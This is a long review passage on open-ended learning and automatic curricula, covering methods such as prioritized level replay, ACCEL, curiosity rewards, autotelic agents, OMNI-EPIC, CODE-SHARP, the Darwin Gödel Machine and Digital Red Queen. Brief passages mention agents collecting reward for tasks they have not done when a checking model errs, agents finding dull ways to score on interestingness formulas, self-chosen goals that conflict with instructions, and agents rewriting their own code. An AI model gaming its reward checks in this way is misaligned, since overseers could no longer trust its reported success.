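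The 2021 paper connected this method to regret. It replaced prediction error with estimates of regret that need no antagonist. One of them takes the highest score the agent has ever achieved on a level and subtracts the score it now expects. The paper also made a change that seems wasteful: the agent plays new random levels only so that the program can score them, and learns nothing from them. Jiang and colleagues argue that learning from random levels pulls the agent towards habits that work in unstructured clutter. If replayed levels make up a fraction p of training, they proved, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within

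2 × (1 − p) × (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

of the best achievable. With p at 0.9, the shortfall could still be a fifth of the whole range of scores. When the agent learns only from replayed levels, it disappears. In the racing and maze tests, training on less data also gave better results on held-out tracks and mazes.

Replay can only choose among randomly generated levels, which are rarely intricate. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which adds POET's idea of altering tasks that have already proved useful. ACCEL starts with empty rooms. After the agent trains on a stored level, the program makes a few random edits to it, such as adding a block or moving the goal. It then tests the agent on the edited copy and stores the copy if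 the estimated regret is high. This works if small edits change regret only a little, so that edited copies of a useful level are likely to be useful too.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested their agents on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, about ten times the size of the training mazes. Agents trained with ACCEL succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts and those trained with prioritized level replay in 25 per cent, while every other method failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping to the wall on one side. That rule works in any maze whose walls are all connected, so the agents had learned something more general than a set of routes.

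ACCEL also trained on POET's walking terrains and produced terrain of comparable difficulty, using a single desktop graphics processor and a small fraction of POET's simulated steps. POET produces many walkers, each specialised for one terrain, whereas ACCEL trains one walker for all of them. That walker solved 12 per cent of freshly generated terrains in POET's hardest class, compared with 1 per cent for prioritized level replay, but it rarely succeeded on terrains modelled on those POET had solved. The comparison with POET is uneven, because each of POET's walkers practised on one exact layout while ACCEL's faced a new random layout each time. Still, it suggests that training for breadth reduced peak skill.

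Some of ACCEL's success comes from starting with simple levels. When Parker-Holder and colleagues removed the simple start, performance dropped, especially for the walker. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) examines the same question in four-legged robots.

*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a loop common to all these methods, in which the current tasks determine what the agent learns and its behaviour then determines the next tasks. Reinforcement learning is already unstable because an agent's experience changes with its policy, and an adaptive curriculum adds a second source of change.

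### Choosing tasks by watching the agent

A score can miss progress that a person would notice. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, July 2026) describes a team in the strategy game StarCraft that gained a clear advantage in numbers, then lost to the last remaining enemy. Its win rate was zero, so a rule based on results might have classed the task as too hard. The paper's system gives a recording of a match to a video-language model, which takes video and text and responds in text. Here the model recommended more practice on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80 per cent.

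The model received one recorded match, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, then output the next task. A separate program converted this output to the nearest valid task. Each curriculum contained 16 tasks drawn from 12 maps. Because skills transfer poorly between StarCraft maps, Pantè and colleagues gave every team the same amount of further training on each of three held-out maps before measuring its win rate. The figures are averages over five runs.

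| How the team chose its earlier tasks | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model watches video | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| Same model, text only | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| At random | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Prioritized level replay (better of two versions) | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| No earlier tasks | 40% | 4% | 16% |

Video made a large difference on two of the maps. The advantage over random choice is clear only on the middle map, because the ranges of uncertainty overlap on the other two. Prioritized level replay did worse than no curriculum, so beating it is weak evidence here. Pantè and colleagues cite Rutherford and colleagues (2024) on a possible weakness of the method, which is that its estimates of regret may favour tasks that are too hard. They also report that training from scratch with settings tuned to each map did better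 on two of the three maps, though finding those settings took about 100 times as much simulated play as the whole video-guided curriculum.

### Can the variety run out?

The video-language model chooses well from a list, but the list is finite. The main objection to the whole approach is that a task generator can offer no more variety than its parameters allow. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can eventually reach the top of its range because its obstacles have a maximum size. Raising the limits would produce wider gaps and taller stumps, but no new kinds of obstacle, such as a locked door. *Enhanced POET* (2020), its successor, attributes the original's failure to show its full potential partly to this limited problem space.

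A task space with more parameters needs a better search method, because useful tasks make up a smaller share of the possibilities and random search is less likely to find them. In the ACCEL experiments, an older curriculum method that had worked with two terrain parameters did badly with eight.

One reply is to let other learning agents supply the variety. An opponent that keeps improving changes the task even when the map stays the same. Samvelyan's method, MAESTRO, uses this in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. It keeps a population of past opponents and stores a separate set of high-regret maps for each one. It then looks for the pair of opponent and map with the highest regret, because choosing the hardest of each separately can miss the most useful combination. For example, an opponent that is harmless in an open arena might be dangerous among narrow corridors.

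Opponents give a system more to learn from a game, but the game stays the same. Wang and colleagues argue that no amount of competition at Go, or at pushing a rival off a pedestal, would produce a system that can write poetry or invent mathematics.

Writing tasks as code removes the fixed list of parameters. A program can define new objects, rules and goals, and in principle anything else a computer can simulate. In *SPADE* (2026), a single AI model both writes runnable environments and acts in them. OMNI-EPIC, which uses language models to guide an open-ended search, also writes its environments as code. This reply is strong in principle, but a model may write only some of what code can express. A model that kept returning to familiar kinds of puzzle would level off even though the programming language imposed no limit. The method also needs a simulator that code can alter, and Pantè and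 colleagues note that one is not always available.

### Worlds from a learned model

Learned world models also remove the need for a hand-built simulator. A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, given what has happened so far and what the agent does. Google DeepMind's Genie models predict video of a place that a person or an agent can walk around in. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that no game engine runs in the background, so the model has to predict how a ball rolls or how light falls on a floor.

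Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a source of unlimited training environments for future agents. It could turn a single picture into a playable world, but according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, the world lasted at most 20 seconds. Genie 3, released in August 2025, starts from a written description and responds in real time. Two of its developers, Jack Parker-Holder and Shlomi Fruchter, say its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to a minute (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Errors build up because the model generates each moment from the ones before. An agent that left a room and came back much later might find it changed, which makes long tasks with many stages hard to set.

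DeepMind first tested Genie 3 with SIMA, an agent that carries out instructions in virtual worlds. Researchers gave SIMA a goal, and Genie 3 generated the results of each action without any information about that goal. The test showed that an agent could act in a generated world. SIMA 2 followed later in 2025. According to *SPADE*, it is based on Google's Gemini model and acquired new skills in unfamiliar games and in worlds generated by Genie 3, with other models setting its tasks and judging its success.

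More recent work has extended the worlds and widened access to them. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced a prototype based on Genie 3 for paying subscribers in the United States. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds* reports a 60-second limit on each generated world. Google has since added real places from its Street View photographs, and heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports that the research team is mainly interested in robotics and disaster simulation. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies prioritized level replay, a method for choosing tasks, to generated worlds.

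World models address the worry about variety better than longer lists of parameters do, because a written prompt can specify a cave, a kitchen or a flooded street. They are still limited by what they learned in training, and a world that looks convincing may get the physics wrong, so an agent could learn a trick that works only there. A new world also doesn't come with a reward. POET could reuse one reward formula because every terrain had a far end to walk to. A generated kitchen needs a source of tasks and a way to check whether the agent has completed them. SIMA 2 uses other models for both, so the agent could learn to get rewarded for tasks it hasn't done when the checking model makes mistakes.

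## The case for agents that set their own goals

In the methods described so far, something outside the agent supplies its tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Cédric Colas and others think that a general learner must invent its own goals, as children do when they play. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes infants who move their eyes and fingers to see what happens and lose interest once they can predict the result. The skills they learn this way later help them with other problems, such as finding food.

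Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most reinforcement learning falls short of how children learn because it still uses predefined tasks and hand-written rewards. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) argues that training on many tasks is necessary but not sufficient for open-ended learning, because the agent must generate its own goals. The argument relies heavily on the comparison with children, who also have parents, teachers and inherited drives. It makes self-set goals a plausible route to general ability but doesn't show that they are the only one.

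### Reward for surprise

An agent without an assigned task still needs a signal to learn from. Intrinsic reward is reward that the agent computes for itself. In Schmidhuber's first version, from 1991, a world model predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent earns more when the prediction is worse:

reward = distance between the predicted observation and the actual one.

When an agent is rewarded for its model's prediction errors, an unfamiliar room produces large rewards. As the model learns to predict the room, the reward shrinks and the agent goes elsewhere. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports that agents trained only on this kind of reward learned to play many Atari games.

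*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that the method assumes errors shrink with experience. A television that shows random images breaks this assumption. Each image is as unpredictable as the last, so the agent earns the most reward by watching forever, and it learns nothing. The 2018 study tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the maze's goal consistently. According to the study, the same problem can arise without true randomness, because anything the model is too weak to predict will hold the agent's attention.

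In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured how random noise affects an agent rewarded for prediction error, using a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half always displayed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half displayed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent soon stayed entirely in the random half. After 35,000 steps, its model's average error on the learnable half was 7.11. A model that guessed grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent had learned nothing useful. An agent that moved at random had an error of 2.35.

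### Reward for getting better

The first proposed solution, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), was to reward an agent when its prediction errors fall over time. Random images never become easier to predict, so the agent should get no reward for watching them.

This approach works only as well as the agent can measure its improvement. In the grid test, an agent rewarded for the drop in error after a single training step finished with an error of 2.94, far better than 7.11 but still worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the remaining gap to noise, since the drop is measured from one observation. Their own method trains a second network to estimate how much of the error will never go away, and rewards the agent only for reducing the rest. It finished with an error of 1.86. They have tried it only on this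 grid, which has no walls and therefore makes random movement unusually effective.

Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan suggested in 2007 that agents could track improvement in skills instead of predictions. For each task, the agent compares its success rates over two periods:

learning progress = |recent success rate − earlier success rate|.

Suppose a robot arm picks a fifth of its attempts at random and divides the rest in proportion to learning progress.

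| Task | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | Share of next attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered: pick up a block | 100% | 100% | 0 | 5% |
| Improving: stack two blocks | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 76% |
| Impossible: touch a lamp that is out of reach | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |
| Random: guess a coin toss | 48% | 52% | 0.04 | 14% |

The arm spends most of its time stacking blocks. It spends a small share guessing the coin toss only because it happened to be luckier in the second period, and averaging over more attempts would reduce that share. Colas and colleagues note that a rule favouring tasks of intermediate difficulty has more trouble here because it cannot distinguish a half-learned skill from a game of chance.

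Taking the absolute value makes the agent return to skills it is losing. If its success at picking up blocks fell from 100 to 70 per cent, that task would also score 0.30. The agent also needs the random attempts, because a task the arm has never completed shows no progress, whether it is impossible or only too hard for now.

### How an autotelic agent works

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates and pursues its own goals. It repeats five steps:

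1. It represents possible goals. Each goal has a compact description, such as a target position or a sentence, and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it.
2. It samples one goal, for example by learning progress.
3. It pursues the goal. The policy receives the goal's description as an input, so a single network can behave differently for each goal.
4. It judges the attempt by applying the goal's function to what happened, which gives the reward.
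5. It updates its policy. More advanced agents also update their goal descriptions, their scoring functions and the rule for choosing goals.

The agent can learn from its failures because it can score any attempt against any goal. A robot that tries to push a ball right but sends it left now has an example of how to push a ball left.

Many of these agents are less independent than the name suggests. People often define the possible goals and the scoring functions, so the agent only chooses among the goals. Other agents build goals from what they have already observed, which limits how far they explore. IMAGINE, a system by Colas and colleagues, avoids this limit by recombining words from goals it has already encountered, so it can attempt things it has never seen. They report that this improved both exploration and generalisation. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual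 Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, also consider how an agent represents goals to be crucial.

### PowerPlay and the simplest unsolved problem

Schmidhuber's PowerPlay removes the given list of goals. It searches for a new task together with a change to the problem-solving program, and accepts the pair if three conditions hold: the old program cannot solve the task, the changed program can, and the changed program still solves every earlier task. The search favours pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, and takes the first one that passes, so in effect it looks for the simplest problem it cannot yet solve.

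At the start, even copying an input to the output would qualify as a new task. Once the program can copy any input, every copying task fails the first condition, so the search has to find something else. Solving an old task with less time or memory also counts as a new task.

The third condition prevents forgetting, but Schmidhuber expects checking old skills to often take much longer than confirming that a task is new. The search could also settle into tiny improvements that are technically new, so he suggests requiring efficiency gains to exceed a minimum size. PowerPlay guarantees that each accepted step adds an ability, but not that the ability is worth having or that the next one can be found with a practical amount of computation.

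### Learning to use joysticks

Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, tested self-chosen goals on a real robot arm. The arm could reach two joysticks, one of which controlled a toy robot that could hit a ball to trigger lights and sounds. There were also eight distractors that the arm could not affect, two of which moved at random. The robot was not told which objects it could control, and each of its goals was to move a particular object in a particular way. The researchers compared five ways of exploring, with one trial of random movement and three trials of each other method. Each trial had 5,000 arm movements.

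| How the robot explored | Result |
|---|---|
| Random arm movements | Varied hand positions, but little else |
| Goals for the ball only | No better than random movements for any object |
| Fixed sequence of objects chosen by people | Good in some trials, bad in others |
| Random goals for all objects | Much better, including lights and sounds |
| Objects chosen by learning progress | About the same as random goals |

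Robots that aimed only at the ball failed because they had not learned to reach the joysticks. Pursuing other goals helped because attempts at one goal sometimes achieved another by accident. When the robot tried to move the left joystick, it moved the right one in about 5 per cent of attempts, but it almost never did so when aiming for hand positions. When it tried to move the right joystick, it moved the toy robot about 15 per cent of the time.

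The experiment supports practising many goals over concentrating on the one that people care about. It gives little support to choosing goals by learning progress, since random goals worked about as well. Engineers also defined the goal spaces, and each method had only three trials.

### Learning progress with a language model

Choosing goals at random is wasteful when most of them are impossible. Measuring an agent's progress on each goal separately takes many tests, and older systems often relied on experts to sort goals into groups. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the text of a goal. Training the model on the result of one goal also changes its predictions for goals with similar meanings. MAGELLAN estimates learning progress without extra tests by subtracting an older version's prediction from the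 current one.

The agent, a small language model with 248 million parameters, practised in a text world called Little-Zoo, where it could pick up objects, grow plants and use them to raise animals. Each of its 25,000 goals paired an instruction with a starting scene, and 80 per cent were impossible. For example, the agent could not grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needed water to grow plants. Only about 25 goals, or 0.1 per cent, involved growing carnivores.

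In eight runs of 500,000 attempts each, MAGELLAN was the only method without goal groups made by experts to reach 90 per cent success in every category. Agents that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. On goals kept out of training, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking. A version with expert-made groups still learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which it could quickly discard.

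MAGELLAN can therefore replace some expert knowledge, but it doesn't provide all of the same benefit. The agent chose from goals that people had supplied, so the experiment tests how to select goals rather than invent them. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small model and controlled world to open-ended learning in the real world.

### Can present systems play?

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) removed the list of goals and the intrinsic reward. They gave each of 13 copies of an AI coding assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.7, control of a body on a simulated island for 30 hours. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and there was no score. Every hour, the island reset and the assistant lost its working context but kept its notes.

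The agents stacked towers, tested how thrown objects moved, and bowled with the rock. Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play drawn from research on people and animals, and found them all: rules the player invents, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity pursued for its own sake. One agent arranged eight cubes in a circle and hopped between them under a rule against touching the ground. Another laid out a clock face and stood on it as the hour hand. One agent discovered that its record of 50 juggling cycles had not involved real catches, so it cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules.

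The agents also learned. In one-hour tests, eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of 13 newcomers. Experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, and newcomers 3.5. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower. Six agents discovered that throwing during a jump sent a block much higher, which the island's designers had not known. To check that the agents' skill came from their notes, the researchers deleted one agent's notes on making extra cubes by throwing the rock, and its average fell from six towers to two. Another agent built taller towers after the researchers erased a false belief about stacking from its notes.

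Present systems can play by these behavioural criteria, though Cloos and colleagues leave open whether they enjoy it. It is also uncertain how spontaneous the play was, because the instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored, and a program told it to continue whenever it stopped. The researchers ran five more agents without that description to test its influence. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about people playing. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples alone cannot explain improvement in an unfamiliar world. The improvement is good evidence of learning, but an agent could learn about the island while imitating human descriptions of play. The study compared the agents with newcomers, so it does not show that an agent learns more from 30 hours of play than from 30 hours of assigned practice.

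### Who decides which goals are worth pursuing?

An agent that chooses its own goals may choose ones that are useless to people. One island agent drew a different figure with its cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat, and never climbed onto a raised platform. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) objects more generally that the world contains far more information than any agent can gather, so a curious one may spend its lifetime on irrelevant facts. Seeking learning progress steers an agent away from random noise but does not solve this problem, because an agent can make steady progress at something pointless.

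Supporters reply that children don't choose their goals in isolation either. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) combines an agent's own exploration with social guidance from observing another agent. Language can also guide an agent. IMAGINE learned to judge its success from descriptions of what it had done, and the goals it invented used the same vocabulary. PowerPlay can take tasks from people alongside its own. Later systems such as Voyager and CODE-SHARP rely on language models to guide the search.

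This reply is convincing about usefulness, but it weakens the claim that the agent must choose its own goals. The more closely people guide those goals, the more the process resembles training on fixed tasks, but an agent with little guidance may drift away from useful goals. Self-chosen goals can also conflict with instructions, which is a safety problem as well as a practical one. Nobody has established how much guidance is enough. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes the long-term development of curiosity, including how it interacts with social learning, as perhaps the field's most important and most difficult challenge.

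## The case for open-ended search guided by language models

An agent that invents its own goals needs a way to tell worthwhile goals from pointless ones, and a language model may provide one. The model has learned from human writing, including a great deal about what people find useful, clever or boring. Edward Hughes, Tim Rocktäschel, Jeff Clune and Jenny Zhang are among the researchers who want to combine language models with open-ended search. They expect the search to find things that are not in the model's training text, and the model to keep it focused on things people would care about.

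### Why superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues define an artificial superhuman intelligence as a system that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no person can match. They argue that a system that could not keep inventing would fall short of people in an important respect, because invention is how individuals and societies build up knowledge and technology.

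They then argue that a model trained on a fixed data set is not open-ended. Their formal definition requires a system's output to stay both new and learnable to some observer. The data must contain learnable patterns, since the model learned them. An observer who studies the same data will eventually learn those patterns too, and the model's output will stop being new to that observer. The output may still always seem new to a person, because nobody can remember as much as the model was trained on.

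Developers keep retraining their models on new data, some of which comes from the models' own conversations, so one could object that the data set isn't fixed. Hughes and colleagues reply that developers should pursue this deliberately. They accept that a superhuman system will have learned from a finite body of data, but they doubt that anyone could collect it in advance, because people seldom record in full how an idea or an invention developed. The system would have to produce much of the data itself, as scientists do when they propose a hypothesis, test it and build on the result.

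Open-ended search systems such as AlphaGo and POET stay within one narrow domain. Hughes and colleagues think a language model can supply the missing breadth, while search gives the model a way to go beyond its training data.

The claim that a superhuman system would keep making discoveries is hard to dispute, but a model trained with fixed rewards might also learn to do research and then keep making discoveries. The argument therefore supports the idea that superhuman intelligence is open-ended more strongly than it supports open-ended training as the way to build it.

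### Two jobs for a language model

In 2019, Clune proposed that researchers build algorithms that generate AI instead of designing a general intelligence by hand. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) explains that these AI-generating algorithms would imitate biological evolution. They would need a space of tasks large enough to include any possible learning environment, a property Clune calls Darwin Completeness. But most environments in such a space would be trivial, repetitive or far too hard, so researchers need a search much faster than evolution's.

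A language model can speed up the search by proposing better variations. Most random changes to code break it, whereas a language model can make a targeted change, such as adding a missing step. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this use to Evolution through Large Models, a system by Lehman and others in which a model trained on code generates the mutations.

The language model also judges which results are interesting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that endlessly arranges silverware in slightly different ways. Rewards for novelty or learning progress would not stop it. Researchers have tried to write formulas for interestingness, but agents tend to find dull ways of scoring well on them. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing these formulas with a language model, which they call a model of interestingness.

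A language model can filter out dull novelty only as well as it can judge what is interesting. Its judgments are based on human writing, and so on what people have found interesting so far. Lehman and Stanley argued against objectives because stepping stones often look unpromising at the time, so the model could discard what the search needs. When AI models replaced the users of Picbreeder, the images they published in the standard set-up were hardly more varied than random choices. Lehman and Stanley still co-authored OMNI, and a filter that is sometimes wrong may be better than endless dull novelty.

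### Voyager, OMNI and OMNI-EPIC

Voyager, from 2023, was an early demonstration of this approach in the block-building game Minecraft. A language model proposed the next task, wrote a program to carry it out, and revised the program when it failed. Once a program worked, Voyager stored it in a library so that later programs could use it. The language model's weights did not change as the agent advanced through the game's technology tree, in which simple tools make better ones possible. However, Voyager relied on ready-made commands for actions such as moving and mining, rather than learning to control its character. The software that provides these commands is 13,000 lines long.

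OMNI trained an agent on tasks weighted by the agent's learning progress. A language model labelled the remaining tasks as interesting or boring, based on what the agent could already do, and OMNI multiplied the weight of every boring task by 0.001. In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. If the agent made equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the rest, weighting by learning progress alone would devote 86 per cent of its practice to boring tasks. If the language model also labelled every task correctly, that share would fall to 0.6 per cent.

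OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone in Crafter and two other simulated worlds. In Crafter, though, the researchers had made the boring tasks by adding numbers to the interesting ones, such as collecting four pieces of wood instead of one. That made the tasks fairly easy for the language model to judge, because recognising a repeated task is much simpler than recognising a promising new one.

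In OMNI-EPIC, language models also write the tasks. The system picks a task at random from its archive and finds the most similar ones, including some that the agent failed. It gives these to a language model, which describes a new task in ordinary words, and another call to a model turns the description into code. For a task such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, the code builds the bridge, moves the segments, rewards progress and ends the attempt if the robot falls. If the code doesn't compile, the model can try to fix it up to five times.

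A second check for interestingness then compares the finished task with its nearest neighbours in the archive. Faldor and colleagues added this check because the model that proposes tasks can see only part of the archive, and because judging whether an idea is good is often easier than coming up with a good one. If the task passes, a simulated robot practises it by reinforcement learning, and the result goes into the archive whether the robot succeeds or fails.

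OMNI-EPIC's language models write the reward as well as the world, so it comes closer than POET to the changing objective that POET's inventors wanted. But the version that Faldor and colleagues built writes code for only one physics simulator, and most of their results use a robot with six actions. It also trains a separate agent for each task, so the archive can grow more varied without any single agent becoming more general.

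### Skills stored as reward programs

In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) train one agent on all the skills their system discovers. Each skill is a short program containing a test for success and a list of requirements. If a requirement is not met, the program points to an earlier skill that would meet it.

To make a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent needs wood, stone and a crafting table. If it has wood but no stone, the program switches it to the skill for mining stone. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, so an agent without one is switched to the skill for making that. The program repeats these checks at every step, and the agent earns a reward each time it completes one of the skills along the way. To learn a new skill, the agent therefore has to learn only the part that its earlier skills don't cover.

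A language model proposes new skills and writes their programs. Another call to the model selects up to two of them, checking that they are correct, feasible and different from existing skills. A copy of the agent then practises each one, and the skill enters the archive only if the agent's success rate rises by at least five percentage points. This process filters skills for both interestingness and learning progress. The language model also rewrites skills that the agent often fails, for example by putting requirements in a better order.

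Bornemann and colleagues tested the agents on human-written lists of achievements that the system had not seen. One of the other methods, ELLM, rewards an agent when its actions match goals that a language model suggests. The table gives the median success rate across achievements, with the average in brackets.

| Method | Craftax-Classic (based on Crafter) | XLand-MiniGrid (rules vary) | AI2-THOR (3D kitchen) |
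|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-SHARP | 94.8% (67.2%) | 79.2% (61.6%) | 66.7% (56.1%) |
| CODE-SHARP with each full sequence written out | 38.9% (44.2%) | 6.1% (22.8%) | 33.3% (44.0%) |
| OMNI | 15.8% (39.2%) | 2.2% (19.3%) | 0% (20.1%) |
| ELLM | 8.1% (39.8%) | 29.7% (45.4%) | 0% (22.0%) |

The advantage looks larger in the medians than in the averages because the other methods mastered the easy achievements and failed most of the rest. CODE-SHARP's main strength was in long sequences of steps. In Craftax-Classic, its agents made iron tools in more than 94 per cent of attempts and mined diamonds, which can take nine earlier steps, in 16 per cent. Writing out each full sequence instead of linking skills together removed much of this advantage, so the way the archive stores skills mattered as well as the ideas the model generated.

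In a longer run of about three days, the system discovered an average of 90 skills in a larger version of the game. One skill rewarded the agent for walking to the edge of a lit area in a dark mine, and the next rewarded it for placing a torch there. Alternating between the two made the agent explore the mine, although neither explicitly rewarded exploration. A language model then combined the agent's skills to attempt four difficult sets of tasks. The agent scored 50.5 overall, about the same as an agent trained on the game's own rewards and then on each set of tasks, which scored 47.9.

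CODE-SHARP had a lot of help in the two grid games because the language model could read their source code, which contained every object and rule and much of the order in which the agent should learn things. In the kitchen, the model saw only the starting scene, and success fell to 6.9 per cent on achievements with four or more parts. Bornemann and colleagues acknowledge that when information is limited, the results depend heavily on what the model already knows about such places. The experiments are good evidence that a language model can turn a description of a world into a useful course of training, but weaker evidence about worlds that nobody has described.

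### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, turned the search on the agent itself. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. In practice such proofs are out of reach. Nobody can prove, for instance, that a new tool will make a coding agent better, because that depends on how the underlying language model uses it. The Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result:

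1. People supply one simple coding agent. It consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files.
2. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents, which at first contains only this one.
3. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
4. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
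5. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then another 50 if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt 200 in all.
6. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system then returns to step 2.

The language model's weights never change, so all the improvement comes from the code around it. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

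weight = [1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5)))] × [1 / (1 + number of working children)].

The first part favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents the system has seldom used. An agent that solves half its tasks but already has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves a fifth and has no children gets 0.047, so the two are almost equally likely to be chosen.

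Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of whether agents can fix reported problems in existing software projects. Among other changes, the agents learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to try several solutions and choose the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the system on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

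| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance most, but that version was a weak comparison because one bad change made every later improvement harder. The version that always built on the best agent could go back after a mistake, and it reached 39.7 per cent. Building on less successful agents as well added a further ten points. The final agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents, at rounds 4 and 56, much as POET's walker gained from practising on stumps. Letting agents modify themselves also helped, as progress soon slowed when the original agent made every change.

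Some of the improvements worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the final one solved 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 36.8 per cent of the full benchmark, barely above the original agent's 35.6 per cent. The gains therefore depended partly on the model and tasks used to evolve the agents.

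The Darwin Gödel Machine uses open-ended search to pursue a fixed goal, a higher benchmark score. Its designers also fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could change its tasks as well as its agents. Other researchers have since loosened some of the rules. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents can also edit their own procedure for modifying themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of a whole branch of the family tree instead of a single agent.

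### An objective that changes with the opponents

One way to keep changing the goal is to make the agents compete. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. The warriors are written in a language that is rare in models' training data, and a warrior that GPT-4.1 mini wrote without search beat only 1.7 per cent of human-made ones on average.

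Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-made opponents. The language model made the changes, and MAP-Elites kept warriors that behaved in different ways. Together, these warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the opponents. But a typical warrior could beat or tie with only 27.9 per cent, because each had specialised against one opponent.

In each round, Digital Red Queen evolves a new warrior that has to fight all the previous winners at once, so the target changes every time. Over 96 runs, the warriors became steadily better against human-made opponents that they had not trained against, and one of the best beat 80 per cent of them. Compared with runs that used only the latest winner as an opponent, runs that used all the previous winners produced 77 per cent fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

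These results support the idea that a changing objective can produce more general ability than a fixed one. They give less reason to expect endless variety. Warriors from separate runs grew more alike in behaviour, though their code stayed different, as if they were approaching one good all-round strategy. Within each run, behaviour also changed less from round to round, partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of the growing pool of opponents. Kumar and colleagues call the convergence weak, and it appears only when they combine many runs, but competition in a single game still seems to favour competence over novelty.

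### The AI Scientist

Research is a harder test of a language model's judgement, because there is no opponent or score to show whether an idea is worth pursuing. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) presents the AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning studies from first idea to finished paper. It builds an archive of ideas and discards those that resemble published work. In one mode, it rates each idea out of ten for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then writes code, runs experiments, follows up the more promising results, and writes a paper that another AI system reviews.

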